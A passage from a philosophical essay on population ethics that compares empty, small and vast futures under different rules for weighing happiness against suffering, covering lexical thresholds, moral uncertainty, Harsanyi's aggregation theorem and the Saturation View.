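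Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve raise the technical objection that the steps might get ever smaller, so that we approach mild discomfort without reaching it. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* concludes that this flaw is easy to repair. The temperature version avoids it by lowering the heat by ten degrees at each step.

Vinding replies that temperature is a poor guide to suffering. Someone who spent years at 50 °C would soon feel much worse than uncomfortably hot, so the last member of the sequence may contain a great deal of extreme suffering. To test a threshold, we have to compare extreme suffering with many separate moments that are never more than uncomfortable. Vinding suggests placing the threshold where suffering becomes so unbearable that the sufferer cannot consent to it. Whether a pain reaches that point depends on its intensity, its duration and the person. It may also be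 a matter of degree, with unclear cases between the clear ones.

This answers the temperature example, but we can construct another sequence from experiences that are each slightly less unbearable than the last. In its discussion of lexicality, the Center for Reducing Suffering therefore argues that there could be a break between very similar states. For example, no number of neutral moments is as bad as one very slightly bad moment, although the difference between them is tiny. Justin Klocksiem similarly places a break between "discomfort" and "genuine pain". The comparison with neutral moments is of limited help here, because they don't add up to anything bad only because none of them is bad at all, whereas even slight discomfort is already bad.

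Another reply, from Vinding (2020) in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, does not require an abrupt break. It applies a theorem by Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz that distinguishes the claim that a single instance of something is worse than any number of milder bads from the claim that *some* number of instances is. Suppose that a second of torture has a badness of 1, and that the combined badness of stubbed toes approaches 2.5 as their number grows but never reaches it. Enough stubbed toes are then worse than one or two seconds of torture, but no number of them is worse than three seconds.

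In the sequence that runs from one stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torture, enough copies of each harm are worse than one instance of the next. For example, two copies of the two-second torture have a badness of 4, compared with 3 for the three-second torture. Yet no number of stubbed toes is as bad as three seconds of torture. The sequence argument therefore fails, because we can't always combine the small steps into one large step.

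Vinding's reply works only if the total badness of stubbed toes levels off as their number grows, which conflicts with separability when the toes belong to different people. The first part of Mogensen's proof shows that, given separability, if 1,000 slightly bad lives are at least as bad as one tortured life, then 3,000 are at least as bad as three tortured lives. Anyone who reaches the threshold through Mogensen's premises must therefore accept a sharp break somewhere in any finite sequence of lives from tortured to slightly bad. Vinding's reply can still apply to moments within one life, where separability between people is not at issue.

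Opponents of thresholds also make assumptions. As Vinding points out, claiming that enough mild discomforts add up to a day of torture requires placing both on a single numerical scale that is valid across people. To say that each step in the sequence makes things worse, one must already have judged how much longer a milder pain has to last to be worse than a more intense one. The argument gives someone who doubts that judgement no reason to accept it.

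### Denying that happiness makes up for suffering

Some people deny that happiness can compensate for even mild suffering. *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering* (Vinding, 2020) surveys several views of this kind. Clark Wolf thinks happiness is good but not the opposite of suffering in a way that would let the two cancel out. Richard Ryder and Stevan Harnad allow compensation within one person's life but not between people. Epicurean and some Buddhist thinkers hold that the value of happiness lies mainly in the absence of anything bad. Others hold that ethics is about solving problems, and that failing to create a happy person leaves nobody with a problem.

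In *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, Knutsson (2021) describes a less sweeping view. On this view, a future with enough lifelong torture is bad whatever else it contains, but enough good things can always make up for slight unpleasantness.

People who think that happiness can always make up for suffering have to accept some unpleasant conclusions. If one person is horrifically tortured in the Colosseum, a large enough crowd could enjoy the spectacle so much that the world is better for it. This follows even if suffering counts for much more than happiness, as long as its extra weight is constant and finite. Denying that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering avoids this result, but has a drawback in milder cases. Leuven and Višak imagine a population whose members are neither suffering nor particularly happy. A brief, mild pain for one of them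 would make everyone else's life blissful. On Ryder's view, it would be wrong to cause the pain.

Vinding suggests that "not particularly happy" makes us picture people who are slightly dissatisfied. He thinks that if they are perfectly untroubled, it is less obvious that anyone should suffer to make them blissful. He also notes that someone could accept the pain on the grounds that the others' unfulfilled wish for a better life is itself bad. But if they are untroubled and have no such wish, anyone who denies that bliss can compensate for the pain must still refuse them the bliss, and many people will find that hard to accept.

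Critics also object that if happiness could never make up for suffering, it would be better to end a blissful world painlessly than to let it continue with a single pinprick. Vinding replies that destroying a world involves other bads, and that symmetric views can have a similar implication. If happiness and suffering were exactly balanced apart from one future pinprick, a utilitarian who counted nothing else would also have to prefer the painless end. The parallel is limited, because the symmetric view implies this only when the rest is exactly balanced, while the strictest denial of compensation implies it however much bliss there is.

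People who deny that happiness can compensate for suffering don't need an exchange rate between pain and pleasure, but they still need to compare pains. For example, they have to decide whether a million headaches are worse than a day of torture, and sequence arguments apply to that question too.

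## Comparing an empty, a small and a vast future

Whether Empty, Small or Vast is best depends heavily on the rule we use to score them. Small has 10 billion lives and Vast has 10<sup>16</sup>. In both, one life in a thousand is miserable and the rest are happy. In the table below, a happy life counts +1 and a miserable life −1, unless the row gives misery another weight. The bounded rules use *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 10<sup>9</sup>), where *x* is a number of lives.

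| Rule | Small | Vast | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, equal weights | 9.99 × 10<sup>9</sup> − 10<sup>7</sup> = 9.98 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 9.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> − 10<sup>13</sup> = 9.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Vast, Small, Empty |
| Total, misery × 2,000 | 9.99 × 10<sup>9</sup> − 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> = −1.001 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 9.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> − 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> = −1.001 × 10<sup>16</sup> | Empty, Small, Vast |
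| Average | 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998 | 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998 | Small and Vast tie, then Empty |
| Joint, bounded | *f*(9.98 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 0.909 | *f*(9.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 0.9999999 | Vast, Small, Empty |
| Separate, both bounded | 0.909 − 0.010 = 0.899 | 0.9999999 − 0.9999 = 0.0001 | Small, Vast, Empty |
| Separate, only happiness bounded | 0.909 − 10<sup>7</sup>/10<sup>9</sup> = 0.899 | 0.9999999 − 10<sup>13</sup>/10<sup>9</sup> = −9,999 | Small, Empty, Vast |
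| Lexical threshold, misery past it | 10<sup>7</sup> lives beyond compensation | 10<sup>13</sup> lives beyond compensation | Empty, Small, Vast |

Empty scores 0 under every rule. On the average view this is a convention, since Empty has nobody to average over. As in the earlier tables, we can't compare scores across rows.

On the total views, a future's score is the number of lives multiplied by the average score per life, so size never changes whether the score is positive or negative. The average is 0.998 with equal weights and −1.001 when misery counts 2,000 times as much. In either case, Vast's score is a million times Small's. If someone's weight for misery rises from 998 to 1,000, Vast goes from the best of the three futures to the worst. On the average view, Small and Vast have the same score.

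Separate aggregation ranks Small first because happiness gets close to its ceiling much sooner than misery does. The happy lives in Small produce 91 per cent of all the value that happiness can add, so the extra ones in Vast can add only 0.09. The misery in Small subtracts only 0.01, and further misery can subtract another 0.99. If we enlarge Small in the same proportions, its score rises to 0.94 at about 32 billion lives and then falls. If only happiness has a ceiling, the score drops below zero at about a trillion lives. With joint aggregation, the score never falls as Small grows.

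All three bounded results depend on the constant 10<sup>9</sup>. If we use 10<sup>20</sup> instead, even Vast lies on the nearly straight part of the curve, and it is about a million times as good as Small under all three rules.

### When the facts decide

Suppose new evidence changes the share of lives we expect to be miserable, but this share is still the same in Small and Vast. The next table shows which future is best under five of the rules.

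| Share of lives that are miserable | Equal weights | Misery × 100 | Misery × 2,000 | Separate, both bounded | Lexical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vast | Vast | Vast | Vast | Vast |
| 1 in a billion | Vast | Vast | Vast | Vast | Empty |
| 1 in 1,000 | Vast | Vast | Empty | Small | Empty |
| 1 in 50 | Vast | Empty | Empty | Small | Empty |
| 6 in 10 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

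If no lives are miserable, or if most are, people who hold these five views agree about which future is best. Otherwise, they can share a forecast and still disagree. On a total view that counts misery *k* times as heavily as happiness, a future is better than Empty if fewer than one life in *k* + 1 is miserable. So someone who uses a weight of 1 and someone who uses a weight of 100 disagree about whether Vast is better than Empty only when the share of miserable lives is between 1 in 101 and 1 in 2. Evidence that lowered the forecast from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 would end their disagreement, even if neither changed their values.

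With separate aggregation and both ceilings, Vast is better than Small only if fewer than about one life in 100 million is miserable. Nobody can forecast the share of miserable lives in the distant future that precisely.

Some people would reject even the first row. Knutsson believes that positive welfare doesn't exist and that the best possible population size is zero. On that view, a world of happy lives can't be better than Empty.

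In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus concludes that the more the ratio of good to bad someone expects in the future exceeds the ratio they require, the stronger their reason to work on preventing extinction. If the expected ratio falls short, they have more reason to prevent astronomical suffering or improve the future in other ways. Althaus calls this reasoning simplistic because it ignores how easy each problem is to work on and how many people are already doing so.

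### Common mistakes

One easy mistake is to change units partway through a calculation. Suppose someone would accept an hour of torture only in return for 2,000 hours of ordinary happiness, and therefore scores each miserable life at −2,000. This applies a rate for hours to whole lives. If a miserable life contains torture for one hour in a hundred and is otherwise ordinarily happy, its score is 0.99 − 0.01 × 2,000, or about −19. Small then scores about 9.8 billion instead of −10 billion. A likely sign of this mistake is a rate given without saying what is traded for what.

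The choice of unit can also hide an exchange rate between happy and miserable lives. The curve for happiness starts with a slope of 1/10<sup>9</sup>, so when only happiness has a ceiling, dividing the number of miserable lives by 10<sup>9</sup> makes the first miserable life cancel the first happy one. Dividing by 10<sup>6</sup> instead makes each miserable life count a thousand times as much, though it may look like a harmless change of units. The value of Small then falls from 0.899 to −9.1.

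Another mistake is to count the same weight twice. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, warns against double-counting evidence when adding up arguments about the future, and the same can happen when scoring lives. A person might score a miserable life at −40 because misery is so intense, then multiply by 40 because intense misery matters so much. The weight becomes 1,600, and Small changes from clearly better than Empty to clearly worse. If the same reason supports both numbers, we should probably drop one of them.

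People also call a population "net positive" without stating a rate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, infer from surveys that current human welfare is positive on most consequentialist views, since most people report more positive than negative emotions. They add that this could be wrong if the worst-off suffer intensely enough. With a stated rate, readers could work out how intense that suffering would have to be, as they can for Small from the limit of 999.

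### Preventing extinction or preventing suffering

In March 2025, participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* discussed whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. For the three futures here, the answer depends on the weight given to misery. With equal weights, getting Vast instead of Empty is worth 9.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>, while making every miserable life in Vast happy is worth only 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, about 500 times less. If misery counts 499 times as much as happiness, the two are equally valuable. A person who gives misery slightly more weight than that can still think Vast is well worth having, but will give higher priority to removing its misery.

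Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing extinction is good in expectation on most consequentialist views, but they do not get this result by extrapolating from the present. Their model of a civilisation like ours spreading through space gives a positive value if each animal is weighted by its number of neurons, and a negative value if it is weighted by the square root of that number. Using the square root gives the suffering of small wild animals much more weight, because an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons then counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth.

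Their main argument is that powerful future agents will probably care about things that we also value or are neutral towards, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we find bad. They also doubt that human extinction would leave space empty, because another species, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might colonise it instead, possibly with worse results.

Anthis is less optimistic. Factory farming and the suffering of wild animals are arguably the two largest sources of suffering today, and people arguably intend neither. Future societies may also contain vast numbers of small, strange digital minds with no political power. Anthis scored the arguments on both sides and combined the scores in several ways, including linear and logarithmic ones. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. (Even adding up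 arguments requires a choice of scale.)

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a good reason to expect more good than bad from agents who can shape the world as they like. Their argument gives much weaker support for the ratio of 1,000 to 1 that someone who gives misery a very high weight would need. They acknowledge that strongly suffering-focused views may count against colonising space even if the ratio of good to bad is much better than today's.

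*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor 2017) defines a risk of astronomical suffering as one that could bring severe suffering vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The suffering need not outweigh the happiness. If we count only humans, Vast plausibly qualifies, because it has about a hundred times as many miserable lives as there have been people, though it also has 999 happy lives for each miserable one. Sotala and Gloor say that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering if even more happiness were impossible without it, while people with suffering-focused views might refuse. They recommend looking for measures that reduce one of these risks without increasing the other.

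Rozendal (2019) argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that reducing the sources of extinction risk could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction. This is because the same sources can cause global catastrophes that humanity survives, which Rozendal expects to make the long-term future worse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, however, argues that even people who care mainly about the long-term future have many options that rival reducing existential risk.

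The totals also leave out anything besides welfare. Fanciullo explains in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists think humanity's existence has a value of its own, which would be another reason to prevent extinction.

Many people accept the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that adding happy lives makes a world neither better nor worse, whereas adding miserable lives makes it worse. This seems to imply that Empty is better than Small, because Small's 10 million miserable lives make it worse and its 9.99 billion happy lives don't make it better. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. Suppose one person has welfare 5, and we add two people at 1 each. According to the asymmetry, this makes the world no worse. If we then change the newcomers' levels to −1 and 5, one loses 2 and the other gains 4, which seems to be an improvement. The original world is therefore no better than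 a world with one more miserable life and one more happy life. Happy lives can apparently cancel something bad without being good themselves. But by similar reasoning they can also cancel something good, so the asymmetry may not support human survival either.

Attitudes to risk matter too. Mogensen discusses a model by Richard Pettigrew in which humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a long and very happy future, worth 10<sup>19</sup>, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a long and miserable one, worth −10<sup>19</sup>. Most of the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future worth 10<sup>11</sup>. The expected value of survival is strongly positive, at about 10<sup>14</sup> − 10<sup>12</sup>. Pettigrew also considers a cautious rule that squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. Under this rule, extinction looks better than survival, because the happy future gets a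 weight of 1 in 10 billion and contributes only 10<sup>9</sup>, while the miserable one gets about 2 in 10 million and contributes −2 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

Mogensen replies that there may be enormous amounts of happiness or suffering elsewhere in the universe. If we are uncertain about these amounts, the total is uncertain whether or not humanity survives, so extinction is no longer the safe option. Under some crude assumptions about life elsewhere, the cautious rule favours survival again.

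### Being uncertain about the scale

Few people can be sure that one of these rules is right. Some philosophers think that uncertainty about values should not affect our choices, but many others recommend averaging the scores from different views, weighted by our confidence in each. To do that, we have to put the views on a common scale.

Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that misery and happiness have equal weight, and 10 per cent confident that misery counts 10,000 times as much. If a happy life is worth 1 on both views, the average score of a miserable life is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10,000) = −1,000.9, and Small and Vast are slightly worse than Empty. But we could instead assume that a miserable life is worth −1 on both views. A happy life is then worth 1 on one view and 0.0001 on the other, or about 0.9 on average. About 1.1 happy lives now make up for a miserable one, and Vast is the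 best future by far. Multiplying all of a view's scores by the same number doesn't change its rankings, so we can't tell from the rankings which assumption is right.

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use three views to illustrate the problem. The first sets no limits on value, the second limits it above and below, and the third limits it only above. They give the three views equal credence and assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1.

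| Outcome | No limits | Limits above and below | Upper limit only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

Averaged across the three views, the common-sense utopia around one star is as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best future and a 47 per cent chance of extinction. This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Under the same assumption, the view with only an upper limit dominates any choice that carries a serious risk of the worst future.

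Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If we give the near-best future the value of the best feasible future, and dystopia the value of the worst, we get the following averages.

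| What we assume the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 | Safety |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside |
| The gap between extinction and the worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside |
| Different gaps for different pairs of views | 167 | 1,667 | Upside |

The method in the last row compares the views in pairs. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. If it is worth −10,000, the best future is worth 10,000 on the view without limits. The best future is plausibly worth 1 on both views with an upper limit. The view without limits therefore has by far the most influence.

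Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider giving each view's scores the same spread, or variance, across all possible outcomes. This requires a probability for each outcome. With the numbers they chose, safety scored slightly higher than the other option.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object to using the best and worst feasible futures to set the scale, because the value of those futures depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to cut the weight of the view without limits to less than a billionth of what it had been, even in choices whose effects had not changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill find equal variance and the pairwise method more plausible. Both make the gap between extinction and the best future larger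 on the view without limits, so that view largely determines the choice between options that are better than extinction. They mention a possible reply, that on a view without limits the most important universes should be those where far more value is achievable than in ours, so the view should have little influence here.

It's not obvious which values the views agree on. Suppose we give equal credence to the total view with equal weights, separate aggregation with both ceilings, and separate aggregation with a ceiling only on happiness. If all three agree on the value of the first happy life, Vast is the best of the three futures by a factor of almost a million. If we instead give a score of 1 to the future each view ranks highest, Small averages about 0.67 and Vast about −3,700. The pairwise method supports the first assumption here. If the total view and the view with a ceiling only on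 happiness agree on how bad a miserable life is, and the two views with ceilings agree on how much value happiness can add, then all three also agree on the value of the first happy life.

Some mixtures of views are easier to handle because the views already share a unit. Mogensen considers someone who is unsure whether adding a life makes the world better whenever its welfare is above zero, or only when it is above some positive critical level. If they give 40 per cent credence to a critical level of 2 and the rest to zero, they should mostly act as if the level were 0.8. The average life in Small and Vast scores 0.998, which is above that level, so Vast is best. At 60 per cent credence, the level rises to 1.2, so Empty is best because the average life now falls below it.

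The average view is harder to combine with a critical-level view. Adding one life to a huge population barely changes the average, but on a critical-level view the life counts as much as it would in a small population. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argue that, in large enough populations, the critical-level view will therefore outweigh the average view even if we have little confidence in it. This requires a conversion rate between the views that doesn't depend on population size. Mogensen points out that we can avoid the result by equalising the variance of each view's scores over only the options we currently have. With just two options, the gap between them is then equally important on every view, so the option favoured by views with more total credence wins. But adding a third option can change the scale, and therefore the ranking of the original two.

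Lexical views are even harder to include, because no finite score for misery can represent them. If we score misery as minus infinity, the slightest credence in a lexical view is enough to rank Empty first. If we leave lexical views out of the average, we treat them as certainly false.

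## Justifying a choice of scale

To average several views, we need reasons for trusting some scales more than others. We can test an argument for a scale by asking whether someone who doubts the scale could accept the argument's premises. If only people who already endorse the scale would accept them, the argument may clarify their view, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.

### Reading value off experience

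The most direct defence of a scale is that we can feel how good or bad an experience is. Rawlette argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that pleasure is intrinsically good and pain intrinsically bad by definition, because we get our idea of intrinsic value from how these experiences feel. On this view, called *analytic hedonism*, some claims about value are also claims of fact, and we observe that they are true whenever we feel pain.

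David Hume claimed that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Rawlette replies by imagining a scientist who lists every quality of conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, and the scientist can describe them only by calling one good and the other bad. If so, an accurate description of experience already contains a value. But a critic could suggest the words "pleasant" and "unpleasant" instead, and the dispute would then be about whether those words express a value judgement.

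G. E. Moore's *open question argument* is an objection to this kind of definition. "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not, so "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses. We can sensibly deny that a pleasure is good overall, since it may do harm later, but according to Rawlette it makes no sense to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

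That claim is easy to reject, because people can deny that pleasure is intrinsically good without calling it bad. Bloomfield and LaGuardia, in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, argue that pain and pleasure have only instrumental value, which comes from their evolutionary function. They may be wrong, but they seem to understand the word "pleasure".

Another objection is that pain is bad only because of our attitude to it. Christine Korsgaard points out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser can help, though the sensations stay the same. Rawlette replies that pain usually has two parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness, and that morphine or a lobotomy can remove the second and leave the first. The feeling of badness can't just be a plan to escape, because newborn babies feel pain and can't make plans. It can't just be avoidance behaviour either, because the body sometimes pulls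 away by reflex without any conscious pain. This is fairly good evidence that unpleasantness is something we feel. Hume and Moore raised the separate question of whether the feeling is also a reason for anyone to act.

A scale must also set how much each pain and pleasure counts. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, suggests that a severely painful experience gives the person who has it evidence that it is bad "in some way". Someone who gives misery a weight of 1 and someone who gives it a weight of 2,000 can both accept that. Rawlette goes further and cites research by Michel Cabanac and others, in which people rated pleasures and displeasures on a common scale and then tended to choose whatever gave the highest sum. But a person who rates a cold room at −5 may mean that it would take a pleasure of +5 to make staying there worthwhile. The ratings would then predict the choices because they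 already reflect which trades the person would accept.

Even someone with perfect access to their own pain could not learn from it how to add it to other people's. Rawlette gives reasons for caring equally about everybody's pain, for instance that pain seems to the sufferer to be a reason for anyone to help, and that there may be no deep self that makes my future pain matter more to me than yours does. But equal concern does not settle how to add the pain up. Nobody feels the combined misery of ten million people, so nobody can notice whether it is ten million times as bad as one person's.

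### Choosing as if one lived every life

Another approach starts with the trades that people would accept within their own lives. An hour at the dentist is worth it if it prevents a worse toothache later. To apply the same reasoning to Small or Vast, we have to assume that a benefit to one person can make up for a harm to another. John Rawls objected that utilitarians extend "the principle of choice for one man" to a whole society. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes his conclusion that they end up "conflating all persons into one".

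Defenders of an *impartial observer* make this extension deliberately. Forethought's paper on the Saturation View mentions a version by C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, which MacAskill adapted in *What We Owe the Future*. In this version, we ask which future would be best for us if we had to live through every life in it. The economist John Harsanyi instead proposed a rational, sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

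Both devices are meant to ensure that it doesn't matter who gets the benefits, but they can give different results when populations differ in size. Harsanyi's observer would face the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a miserable life in Small and in Vast, and so would have no reason to prefer either. An observer who had to live every life and added them up with equal weights would find Vast a million times as good. Choosing an observer is therefore much like choosing between the average view and the total view.

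Neither observer is defined as having a particular exchange rate between pain and pleasure. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Utilitarians Should Accept that Some Suffering Cannot be “Offset”* tries to find one by imagining an ideal observer who makes no errors of reasoning, knows exactly what every experience feels like and will live everybody's life. The post's author would refuse 70 years of the worst conceivable torture no matter how much bliss followed, and expects to refuse even if ideally rational. A commenter thinks it would be rational for the observer to accept. The post also stipulates that the observer cares about pleasure and suffering in exact proportion to their significance, but the author and the commenter disagree about that proportion.

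The same is true of how the total is calculated. An observer who counts every moment of experience separately arrives most naturally at the total view. An observer who treats all beings as parts of one person, as MacAskill suggests, and who would want variety in an endless life arrives at something like the Saturation View. Both observers apply to the world the rule they already use for a single life.

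### Deriving the sum from axioms

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took it for granted that we should sum welfare, and Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it. To see the central idea of one of his proofs, suppose Ann wants an apple and Bob a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether they both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In the other, it decides which of them gets the fruit they want and which gets a coconut.

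Ann has the same chance of an apple in each lottery, and Bob has the same chance of a strawberry. Harsanyi's proof uses a principle called *Ex-Ante Pareto*, which implies that two lotteries are equally good if they are equally good for everyone. Let *V* be the moral value of an outcome, with a value of 0 if both get coconuts, and suppose that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. Then

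½*V*(both) + ½ × 0 = ½*V*(only Ann) + ½*V*(only Bob)

and so *V*(both) = *V*(only Ann) + *V*(only Bob). The value of benefiting both people is the sum of the values of benefiting each.

None of the premises is about adding up welfare, so they could persuade someone with no opinion about that. But people who reject the sum also have a reason to reject the premises. Suppose that Ann and Bob could each get one unit of exactly the same kind of bliss, and that *x* units of it are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), as in the toy version of the Saturation View. A lottery with equal chances of giving it to both or neither is worth ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, while a lottery that gives it to exactly one of them, with equal chances, is worth ½. Anyone who thinks copies add less will prefer the second lottery, although each person's chances are the same in both. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first, because Ann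 and Bob end up equally well off.

The rule for valuing lotteries comes from expected utility theory. One of that theory's axioms, *continuity*, implies that if a blissful life is better than an ordinary one, and an ordinary one is better than a tortured one, then some chance of torture is worth taking for a chance of bliss. People who risk a terrible accident by driving to a concert seem to accept something similar. But anyone who believes that no happiness can make up for torture can reject continuity, so the proof assumes from the start that there is no lexical threshold.

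Even if we accept all the premises, we are adding up *utilities*, numbers chosen so that a gamble's value is its average utility. Utility might not be proportional to welfare. Compare two people who have 5 units of welfare each with a pair of whom one has 10 and the other none. If utility equals welfare, both pairs have a total utility of 10. If utility is the square root of welfare, the totals are about 4.5 and 3.2, so the equal distribution counts as better. Adding up utilities then gives us prioritarianism, not utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi on these grounds. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen described even the more informative of Harsanyi's two theorems as "primarily a representation theorem".

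We could get back to utilitarianism by adding the premise that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as its expected welfare. Keeping your present welfare would then be exactly as good as a coin toss between doubling it and losing all of it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Someone who accepts the premise already treats value as linear in welfare for risks to one person, and the theorem extends this to differences between people.

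In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way, by denying that "well-being" already has a precise quantitative meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use her analogy with boxes. If your box is "twice the size" of mine, it might have twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and a cube with twice the side length has eight times the volume. If nothing has yet settled what "twice as much welfare" means, we can decide that it means twice the utility, and the sum of utilities becomes the sum of welfare. This is a legitimate way to define a unit, but it makes utilitarianism true partly by definition, and it can't persuade someone who disagrees about which gambles are worth taking.

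Other ways of putting numbers on welfare also rely on assumptions. The *person trade-off*, a method in health economics, measures how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match one person who receives a large one, and so assumes that we can add benefits across people. The time trade-off assumes that we can add them across years. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a more general method that assumes neither, in which people judge whether exchanging one outcome for a second is as good as exchanging a third for a fourth. But then they have to judge the sizes of the differences directly, and we wanted the scale to settle those judgements.

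Different axioms can also support very different scales. Harsanyi's axioms lead to a sum, while Mogensen's premises imply that there is some suffering no happiness can make up for. We can't accept both sets. We can learn from the proofs what we would have to give up to accept each conclusion, but not which set to reject. An AI that is good at mathematics could help by finding more such proofs.

### Fitting a theory to judgements about cases

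Many philosophers choose between axioms by comparing their consequences with judgements about particular cases. They revise whichever seems less secure until the two agree, and call the result *reflective equilibrium*. MacAskill openly builds the Saturation View this way. In Forethought's paper, he says we can think of the types of experience and the distances between them as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". He leaves open whether they also correspond to something independent, such as how similar two experiences are.

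The view's treatment of barely good experiences shows the difference between these two justifications. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill assumes that such experiences can light only a small part of the landscape. One defence is that the landscape represents only variety worth having, and that because we judge the Repugnant Conclusion to be repugnant, we can infer that barely good experiences have little of it. This defence is coherent, but it uses that judgement to construct the view, so avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is no further evidence for the view.

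MacAskill also suggests that we could reach the same assumption without relying on the Repugnant Conclusion. A future in which every experience is barely good would include nothing wonderful, and that seems a terrible loss however many such experiences there are. Someone who has never thought about the Repugnant Conclusion might agree. A defender of the total view will probably say that enough small goods make up for the loss.

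The other defence appeals to similarity. One argument is that barely good experiences cover only a tiny range of welfare levels, so they can't be very varied if variety is even roughly proportional to that range. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the view, which doesn't count welfare as part of an experience's type, so a narrow range of welfare levels might still contain many types. The claim that creative insight has no barely good form is stronger, because it is about the experiences themselves and psychologists could look for counterexamples.

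If psychologists measured how similar any two experiences are, we would have a map that MacAskill had not drawn to suit the theory. But we would still need a curve for how quickly repeated experiences lose value, which no measurement of similarity can provide. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked what would falsify or refine the particular curve. The only available answer seems to be a case where the curve leads to a conclusion we can't accept.

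Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole method. If theorists draw the map and calibrate the measurements to their own intuitions, "the function will deliver the results they want". The essay argues that knowledge of what is worth wanting is scattered among many people, who learn it by trying different ways of living and arguing about them. It therefore values variety as a source of learning rather than as a good in itself. It cites John Stuart Mill on "experiments in living", and Karl Popper's point that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. Theorists who rank distant futures have to guess what people there will come to value.

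Part of this objection applies to every ranking. The total view also rests on judgements, such as that pleasure is good and that a second happy person adds as much as the first. The philosopher Michael Huemer, quoted in *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, makes a similar point against utilitarians who dismiss ethical intuitions: if intuition justifies nothing, they have no reason to think that enjoyment is better than suffering. The Cosmos essay accepts that some futures are much better than others, which is also a ranking, though one without a formula.

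The rest of the objection is about how easily a theory can be made to fit any judgement. The total view, with equal weights, has little that its defenders can adjust, so its conflicts with a judgement are easy to see. Defenders of the Saturation View can adjust its map, its curve and its rule for how far each experience reaches. When readers doubted that varied tortures are worse than uniform ones, MacAskill replied, in the response to comments on Forethought's paper, that the view could treat all bad experiences as a single type. If the view can accommodate either judgement about torture, neither judgement is evidence for it.

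The better evidence for the view comes from cases that it was not adjusted to fit. MacAskill began with the thought that a universe of copies would be impoverished, and found that a curve that fits this thought also gives a reason to refuse gambles on enormous prizes. This gives the view some support, just as a scientific theory gains support by explaining a result that nobody used in developing it. The support is limited, because any curve with a ceiling would give the same reason to refuse the gambles. The curve also implies that added suffering is nearly harmless in a world that already contains a great deal of it, which MacAskill himself judges to be wrong.

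### Equal weights and straight lines as the default

Perhaps the simplest scale needs no justification. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter found the landscape and the curve quite arbitrary and called total utilitarianism "far more elegant". On this view, we should assume that a pleasure cancels an equal pain and that two happy people are twice as good as one, unless somebody proves otherwise. Anyone who proposes a weight of 40, or a ceiling, has to explain where it comes from.

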